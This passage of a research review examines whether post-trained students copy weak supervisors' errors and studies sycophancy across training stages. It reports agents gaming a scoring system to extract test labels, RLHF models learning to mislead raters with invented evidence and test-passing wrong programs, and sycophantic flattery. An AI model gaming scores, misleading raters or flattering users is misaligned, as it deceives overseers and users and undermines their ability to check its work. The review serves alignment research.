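The effect also depends on the starting share. If only 1% of answers agreed at first, the same extra reward would raise the share to 2.7%. A model already confident in the truth therefore has some protection against this kind of training, as well as against pressure in the prompt.

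Average rewards can be misleading when optimization is strong. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0, while 10% of agreeing answers have a reward of 3 and the rest have −0.5. Agreeing answers then have the lower average reward, −0.15, and very weak optimization makes them slightly less common. But at s = 1, the few agreeing answers with high rewards raise the share of agreeing answers from 40% to 63%.

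#### Where the extra reward comes from

The extra reward for agreeing with the user can come from the people who compare answers. In the standard model of these comparisons, if the agreeing answer's reward is one unit higher, raters choose it 73% of the time. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset used to train assistants and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that the bias may be strongest when raters write the prompts themselves, because they may share the misconception in the prompt.

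To see how common the problem is, they took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had an instruction-tuned model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less common on the others. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that optimizing against the reward model used for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others.

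In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained of flattery. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company blamed overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which had weakened other reward signals that limited sycophancy.

#### Reconciling the two results

Reward training can amplify agreement with users even if large tuned models flip their answers less often than their base versions. De Marez and colleagues compared the start and end of whole post-training pipelines, using short answers to questions the models could already answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analysed how one stage of training affects full responses to mistaken users. A pipeline could make a model much more confident in facts during one stage and somewhat more agreeable during another. The second study's formula also predicts little amplification on questions where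 the model is already very confident, which are common in the first study.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues used three tests to separate the training stages. SycEval measures how often a model gives up a correct answer after pushback. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in advice, such as validating users or accepting their assumptions. The third is the opinion test from 2022. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

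| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
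| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The final models gave up fewer correct answers than their base versions but agreed more with opinions and flattered users more. Preference training raised only four of the nine scores, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the increase in social sycophancy had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

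These results do not rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues acknowledge that much of the fine-tuning data came from other language models that had already been through preference training. The students could have learned sycophancy from those models' answers before undergoing preference training themselves.

### Does sycophancy make a student copy more errors?

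It might seem that post-trained students should copy weak supervisors more than base students do. The argument needs three premises:

- Post-trained models defer more to other people's views.
- A weak label acts on the student like a stated opinion.
- The student's tendency to defer survives fine-tuning on weak labels.

Post-trained models are more deferential in some situations but not all. They give up answers more readily in conversation and agree more with opinions. But on factual questions where the prompt includes the claim, tuned models above 7 billion parameters usually change their answers less. Standard weak-to-strong training is closer to the factual case, since the student sees a question and has no earlier answer to defend.

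The weakest premise is that a label works like a stated opinion. A stated opinion is text that the model reads and can discount if the source seems unreliable. In the standard experiment, the label never appears in the student's prompt. Training pushes the student's answer towards the label, and the update is the same whether the label came from a professor or a stranger.

Evidence from inside models also suggests that post-training specifically changes how they handle opinions. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text, in the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The ten strongest heads that carry a stated opinion had more than twice the effect in the Instruct model, while heads that retrieve the answer had barely changed. The strengthened heads have no opinion to carry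 when the prompt doesn't contain one.

The closest thing to a weak label inside a prompt is a worked example with the wrong answer. Gupta and colleagues tested seven cues, including such examples and suggested answers. For each cue, they found a direction in the model's activations that separated cases where it followed the cue from cases where it resisted. The overlap between the directions for different cues was strongest in Qwen and not statistically significant in Llama or OLMo, so a model that follows opinions need not use the same mechanism to follow bad examples. All of these cues were in prompts, and Gupta and colleagues did not train any model on wrong labels.

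A student that defers to what it reads could copy more errors when it can read its supervisor's answer. Burns and colleagues created this situation by putting the weak label in every prompt, and methods that use weak answers as examples come close to it.

In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024), just 120 steps of supervised fine-tuning clearly reduced sycophancy in Llama-2-13B. But the training conversations were designed for this purpose and showed the model defending right answers and correcting wrong ones. Ordinary weak labels don't include such examples, so sycophancy might survive training on them.

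Later training can also change which questions a model yields to pressure on, even if it yields about as often overall. Huang and Cai predicted how much Tülu 3 8B would yield on each question, first using its answers without pressure. Adding data from its own preference-trained checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while adding data from a model with the same base but different training removed only 19%. Weak-to-strong training might likewise change which questions a student yields on, so testing the student beforehand may not show where it will yield afterwards.

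Sycophancy is a poor reason to expect more copying in the standard experiment unless better evidence shows that labels affect students the way opinions do. Post-trained students could still copy more for other reasons, for instance because preference training has taught them what raters tend to get wrong.

#### A direct test

A limited search found no experiment that compares base and tuned students on both sycophancy and error imitation after training on the same weak labels. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 would suit one well, because their developers have released a checkpoint from every stage. It could work as follows:

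1. Measure each checkpoint's answers without pressure, its truth margins and how far a stated opinion moves it.
2. Fine-tune every checkpoint on identical weak labels, using prompts that contain only the question. Train a second set of students with the supervisor's name in the prompt, and a third on labels with the same number of random errors.
3. Test all the students on new questions in three forms: the question alone, the question with the supervisor's name, and the question with a wrong opinion from a user.
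4. On questions that a student answered correctly before training, count how often it now gives the supervisor's wrong answer.

Errors made when the student sees only the question would show imitation. Extra errors when the supervisor's name appears would show that the student had learned to predict a particular labeller. Extra errors after a user's opinion would show sycophancy. Comparing questions with similar starting margins would avoid mistaking differences in confidence for differences in deference.

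A correlation between sycophancy and copying across checkpoints would not prove that one causes the other, since the checkpoints differ in many ways. A stronger test would use targeted fine-tuning to reduce sycophancy in a copy of one checkpoint, then train the original and the copy on the same weak labels. If the targeted fine-tuning left accuracy and confidence unchanged, and the modified copy then learned fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, this would be good evidence that sycophancy contributes to copying.

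### When the supervisor is sycophantic

A supervisor can also pass on sycophancy through its labels. Suppose a prompted judge tends to prefer replies that agree with the user. This mistake is systematic and therefore easy to copy, so a student trained on the judge's labels becomes sycophantic too. Checking the judge on neutral questions would not reveal the problem, because the mistake appears only when a user has stated a view.

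Sycophancy can transfer even when no individual label looks sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied the DPO stage of Olmo 3 7B and measured how often a model dropped a correct answer to a factual question when the user challenged it. The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% afterwards.

Much of the DPO data treats responses from Qwen3-32B as preferred and those from Qwen3-0.6B as rejected. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Training only on these pairs gave the student a sycophancy rate of 35%. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses lowered the rate to 0.6%. Across 15 students trained on responses from different pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

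The sycophancy was hard to predict from the responses themselves. Preferred and rejected responses agreed with the user about equally often (5.9% and 6.4%). When only one of the two accepted a false claim from the user, it was the preferred response just 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples did not reduce sycophancy. This differs from the mechanism Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia describe, in which preferred answers are more likely to agree with the user.

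Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, while six other methods that contrast preferred and rejected answers raised it at least as much as DPO. A supervisor that writes answers for the student to reproduce may therefore pass on less sycophancy than one whose answers are paired with others as preferred or rejected.

In the main experiment, the preferred responses came from a model larger than the student, so it was not a weak-to-strong experiment. Its mechanism could still matter for methods such as Direct-OPD, which compare a small model's probabilities before and after training. If that training made the small model more sycophantic, the comparison could transfer the change to a larger student, even on text that contains no opinions. Blank and colleagues did not test this, but it would be easy to check by measuring sycophancy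 in both versions of the small model before using them.

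## Which pairing best resembles human oversight of post-trained models

No pairing of two models fully reproduces human oversight, so the best choice depends on what an experiment is meant to test. People who oversee a deployed assistant usually work with a model that has already had instruction and preference training, and they judge answers that the model wrote. In the standard weak-to-strong experiment, the student has not had this training and the supervisor does not judge the student's own answers.

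### What an experiment should share with real oversight

Five features affect how far a result carries over:

- The student's training history. A developer correcting a released assistant starts from a post-trained model.
- The supervisor's errors. Students copy systematic mistakes more easily than random ones, and people may make different systematic mistakes from small models.
- The form of feedback. Labels, judgments, written answers and token scores each pass on different things to the student. People in RLHF mostly compare answers.
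- The source of the student's knowledge. A student may have read many people using a skill, or may have developed the skill through practice that no text records.
- Whose outputs the supervisor judges. If the student writes the answers, training can change them in ways that make the supervisor's mistakes more common. A fixed set of weak labels can't show this.

Even a realistic pairing could give overly optimistic results if the test set makes the task too easy. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that common test sets make it too easy to draw out what a model knows, because nothing in them is more salient to the model than the truth, right and wrong examples are balanced, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that each lack one of these properties. In one, a character in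 the prompt agrees with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random. They tested methods that use no labels for the task, or only labels for an easier one, on pretrained Llama 3.1 models, and no method did reliably well.

The table compares five pairings.

| Supervisor | Student | Most realistic feature | Least realistic feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | The student resembles a new model before alignment training | Neither model has learned from people's ratings |
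| Instruct or chat | Base | The supervisor can judge whole replies when prompted | A small chat model's mistakes replace people's |
| Base | Instruct or chat | The student's training history | The supervisor has less practice with assistant tasks than the student |
| Instruct or chat | Instruct or chat | The student's history, and feedback on its own replies | Shared post-training data may make the two models' mistakes alike |
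| People | Instruct or chat | The student's history, the errors and the feedback | Researchers need tasks whose answers they know but the raters can't easily check |

### The case for base students

A base student makes elicitation easier to study. If it improves after training on weak labels, the labels probably drew out something it learned in pretraining. A released Instruct model may have already trained on correct labels for the same kind of task, and outsiders often can't check. For example, a student tested on chat preferences may have already trained on thousands of human comparisons. If it then recovered most of the performance gap, the improvement might be due to those comparisons rather than the weak labels.

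Developers also train base models directly on human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) built two reward models from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, one trained on production-grade human labels and the other on 5,000 comparisons that the pretrained model had labelled itself. Their method searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others, and it rules out contradictions such as preferring both A to B and B to A. They then used each reward model to train an assistant, and the two assistants scored about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. Another production reward model gave these scores, so they do not directly measure people's judgments.

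The same paper includes a rare test of people supervising a base model on a task the model does better. Five annotators read pairs of blog posts and guessed which one a man had written. They were right 60% of the time on test examples, while the model reached 80% when given correct labels or labels from the unsupervised method. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did not bring out its full ability, unsurprisingly, since only 53.8% of those 48 labels were correct.

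Commercial chat models also scored below 80% when asked directly, so post-training evidently doesn't make all of a model's knowledge easy to elicit. But Wen, Ankner and colleagues gave the chat models no labels, so this result doesn't show how well a chat model would learn from a weak supervisor.

### The case for post-trained students

RLHF has two students: the reward model, which learns from people's comparisons, and the assistant, which learns from the reward model. The assistant normally starts from an instruction-tuned model. The reward model often does too, since Burns and colleagues say it is standard practice to start reward models from a model fine-tuned on demonstrations of good behavior. Base students therefore resemble some reward models, such as the ones built from Claude 4 Sonnet, but rarely the assistant.

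The difference between a base student and the model people oversee grows after release. If users find a fault, the developer will probably retrain the existing assistant instead of returning to the base model. That assistant has already learned what earlier raters approved of, which could make it better at understanding new feedback. It could also make it better at imitating its raters' mistakes, which Burns and colleagues call imitation saliency. Experiments with a base student can't show which effect is larger.

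Results from post-trained students are harder to interpret, because PGR can partly reflect what the student could already do before training on weak labels. This is a reason to measure the student's initial performance carefully, but it doesn't make a base student a better model of a deployed assistant.

### Why a small chat model is a poor copy of a human supervisor

A small chat model has less knowledge than its student on almost every subject. People have less knowledge than a capable model on some subjects but more on others, particularly their own preferences. Wen, Ankner and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun. Their unsupervised method did no better than chance because the preference couldn't be inferred from what the model had learned about good poetry, so only the supervisor could supply it. Experiments on science questions or maths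 don't give the supervisor this kind of private knowledge.

People's ratings also have faults that an accuracy score may not capture. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters often answer without holding a real opinion, or understand the same question differently. In two RLHF datasets, the inconsistency leaned in particular directions rather than averaging out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If the majority verdict depends that much on who is counted, PGR has no firm set of correct answers to use.

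People's mistakes can also depend on what the model tells them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discuss some of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently helpful assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

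Oversight of work that nobody can check is more like the condition without feedback. A small classifier gives the same labels however persuasive the student is, while a prompted chat judge can be persuaded, though not necessarily by the arguments that persuade people. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most associated with success. But their participants were taking advice, and paid raters looking for mistakes may be more careful.

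There is some evidence that small models can stand in for people in one respect. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model to write solutions to school maths problems that a small model could check:

1. The small model, the verifier, learned from known answers to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
2. The large model, the prover, was told to be either helpful or sneaky. Reinforcement learning rewarded helpful solutions for being correct and convincing to the verifier, and sneaky ones for being wrong and convincing.
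3. A new verifier trained on solutions from earlier rounds, and the process repeated.

Writing the helpful solutions for a small model made them easier for people to check. Over the rounds, people with 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at judging them.

The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with equal compute, people found the solutions hard to judge. Kirchner and colleagues also found that people got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, which would suggest that similar mistakes fool people and small models. But that result came from a pilot study they describe as potentially flawed. Their verifiers had also trained on correct answers, which people overseeing a more capable system would often lack.

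### Anthropic's chat supervisor and base student

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* is the best-known experiment to pair a chat supervisor with a base student. Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student because the gap between them was large, the smaller model did better than chance, and both were quick to train. They don't argue that this pairing is especially realistic. The supervisor had its own training split for each task and seems to have worked as a fine-tuned classifier, so its earlier chat training may have made little difference.

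The models judged which of two chat replies was better, and whether maths solutions and programs were correct. The researchers tried four methods: training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, unsupervised elicitation, and teaching the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. After seven days of tuning, their best PGR on the chat data was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, working in parallel and sharing results and code, reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

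The agents could submit as many sets of predictions as they liked and see the PGR each time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the method would do on fresh chat data. Some agents exploited the scoring system more directly, for example by changing individual predictions and watching the score to find the correct labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

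The researchers then tried two of the agents' best methods on maths and code, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods themselves. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter still about double what the human-tuned methods achieved. The other had 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student's own judgments before training, which were much weaker for code.

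Several of the agents' methods used the weak labels sparingly. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, looked for a direction in the student's activations that gave consistent verdicts when the two replies swapped places. It used the weak labels to decide which end of that direction meant "better", to choose which examples to trust, and to run one short round of training. It then adjusted the student, without labels, to be confident and consistent. A high PGR from such a method is good evidence about what the base student already knew, but little evidence about whether chat models make good supervisors.

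Using one of these methods on Claude Sonnet 4 raised its score on a held-out test of chat helpfulness by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as the Bayesian method, which had a PGR of only 0.78 on the original chat data. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that the weak result came from how they measured the model's preferences, which they describe as those of "the base model", and they don't attribute it to post-training. The trial changed the model, the data and the training system at once, so it can't show whether a student's training stage affects the result.

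### Pretraining leakage and reinforcement learning

Burns and colleagues warn that their students' skills may have been unrealistically easy to elicit because people had already demonstrated those skills in the pretraining data, a problem they call pretraining leakage. GPT-4's training text very probably contained simple science questions like those in their tests, along with correct answers. A future system that surpasses every expert could not have learned its best answers from human-written text.

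Leakage also affects methods that use no labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that these methods get their supervision from what the model learned in pretraining, so the full process is semi-supervised. Even the blog task, where the model outperformed people, may involve leakage, because the posts come from a public dataset about twenty years old. The model could have read some of them, perhaps alongside details about their authors.

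Burns and colleagues used image models to test whether weak labels can draw out knowledge without leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier. The students had been pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels, yet they became much more accurate than AlexNet. This shows that elicitation without leakage is possible, but image classification is very different from supervising an assistant.

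Reinforcement learning could make experiments either more or less realistic in this respect. A student trained on a reward can find strategies that nobody has written down. Burns and colleagues name reinforcement learning as one way future models may acquire hidden knowledge, and they expect such knowledge to be harder to draw out with weak labels. An experiment on such a student would be closer to the problem they want to solve.

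But post-training can also add a new kind of leakage, because instruction data contain good answers, preference data contain people's judgments, and rewards for correct answers depend on an answer key. A student that was trained on maths with correct rewards has already had better supervision than the weak maths labels it receives later. If reinforcement learning mainly turned occasional successes into regular ones, as *Is it RL or Data?* suggests, much of the student's skill still came from pretraining.

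An invented game would help separate these effects, because no pretraining text could describe it. Researchers could teach the game to two copies of one base model, one by imitating expert play and the other by reinforcement learning, and stop when both played equally well. They would then train both copies on the same weak labels to judge positions. If the copy taught by reinforcement learning gained less from these labels, that would support the concern that its knowledge is harder to elicit.

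### Whether people miss more errors after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to notice. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. People judged 250 answers from each version without knowing which version wrote them. The judges had 3 minutes for each reading answer and 10 minutes for each program, and could run their own tests on the programs.

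For reading, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on general chat preferences. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table gives percentages, and the last two columns show how often people approved a wrong answer on questions that both versions got wrong.

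| Task and reward | Judgments wrong, before | Judgments wrong, after | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

People approved more of the models' answers after RLHF, although the answers were barely more accurate. Less effort can't explain this, since the raters spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests. The reading-comprehension model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Some wrong programs passed all three to five of a rater's tests, though the model had never seen them. This is the best direct evidence that a model trained this way can learn what its raters will check.

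A later review, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), raised serious doubts about how the models were trained. It found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the story. The model being trained saw only the beginning, and about 86% to 88% of examples did not include enough of the story to determine the answer. The model could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, so its main way to earn more reward was to sound convincing. On the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short.

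Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, a newer Llama model and the full stories, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they kept the new model but again withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it for the model being trained, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern still did not return. They did not repeat the human study or test the other two settings. The original researchers told them that the limits on the reward models' information were deliberate.

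The human judgments are still good evidence that people found those particular models' mistakes harder to spot, but they are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. A reward model that can't check the answer resembles a rater facing work beyond their ability, but a student that hasn't read the story has no hidden knowledge for weak supervision to draw out. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a student would do if it knew the right answer and its rater did not.

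Rewarding correct answers can also make a model's work harder to judge. Kirchner and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward only correct final answers to maths problems. The solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. The decline was worst on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve. By contrast, Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that their models misled people much less often when the reward measured true correctness. Both results can hold because a confusing solution can be hard to judge without being persuasive.

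Other studies measure misleading language or persuasion, not whether people notice errors, and their results are mixed. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised evaluators' satisfaction but also increased unverified claims and true but misleading statements. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), reinforcement learning for persuasion made a model's fabrications more obvious but made the model worse at recognising them. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) measured how texts from differently trained models changed 835 people's political attitudes. Supervised training on persuasive arguments had a modest effect (a standardised difference of 0.30), and preference training added almost nothing (0.03). RLHF can make errors harder to notice, but it doesn't always do so.

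### Matching the pairing to the question

| Question | Suitable pairing |
|---|---|
| Can weak labels draw out what a model learned in pretraining? | Base supervisor, base student |
| Does chat training make a supervisor's judgments more useful? | Base and chat versions of one supervisor, both prompted to judge, with the same base student |
| Does post-training make a student easier or harder to correct? | One base supervisor, with base and post-trained versions of one student |
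| Will an assistant learn to exploit an AI judge? | Chat supervisor judging a post-trained student's own answers |
| Can people improve an assistant on work they can't reliably check? | People judging a post-trained student's own answers |

Only people can directly test human oversight of deployed assistants. If using human judges is too expensive, the closest substitute is a chat model judging a post-trained student's own answers. Researchers should also have humans judge a sample of those answers to see whether people and the chat model make the same mistakes. A base supervisor is unrealistic but useful because it shares no post-training data with the student, which removes one possible reason for the two models to make similar mistakes.

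### A factorial experiment

Comparing separate studies can't show which feature caused a difference, because they change several features at once. A factorial experiment would test every combination of three:

- The student is either a base model or the Instruct model built from it.
- The supervisor is a small base model, its Instruct version, or people with three minutes per answer. The small base model would see a few worked examples so that it can give judgments in the right form.
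- The supervisor judges 1,000 of the student's answers once, before training, or judges 250 new answers in each of four rounds as the student changes.

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions. In each one, the student writes the answers and then trains on the supervisor's judgments in the same way. Three runs per condition would make 36 training runs for each task. If the repeated runs share the answers collected before training, people would need about 325 hours to make 6,500 judgments, roughly twice the 150 hours of human work in the study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues.

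Each student should also be tested before training, and a copy of it should be trained on correct judgments to find its ceiling. For each supervisor, another copy of the student should train on correct judgments with random mistakes added at that supervisor's error rate. This control would separate the effect of how often a supervisor is wrong from the effect of which mistakes it makes. Finally, new raters should judge the trained students' answers to measure how often raters approve wrong ones.

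The tasks need answers that the researchers know but people can't reliably find in three minutes, such as answers to questions about long documents. One version could include a misleading cue like those that Canavan and colleagues added. The invented game could be a second task, to test knowledge gained through reinforcement learning. If the budget allows, the experiment could also include checkpoints between the base and Instruct stages, using only model supervisors, since those runs need no extra human judgments.

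The most useful result would be the interaction between student and supervisor. Suppose the base student gains 12 points of accuracy from the small Instruct model's judgments and 9 points from people's. The Instruct student gains 6 points and 0 points. The interaction is then

(0 − 6) − (9 − 12) = −3

Replacing the small model with people lowers the base student's score by 3 points and the Instruct student's by 6. An experiment with only base students would therefore underestimate how much worse people are than the small model at improving a post-trained assistant. If the two drops were reliably about equal across several tasks, researchers could use cheap model supervisors to compare base and post-trained students, and use people only to measure the overall difference between human and model supervision.
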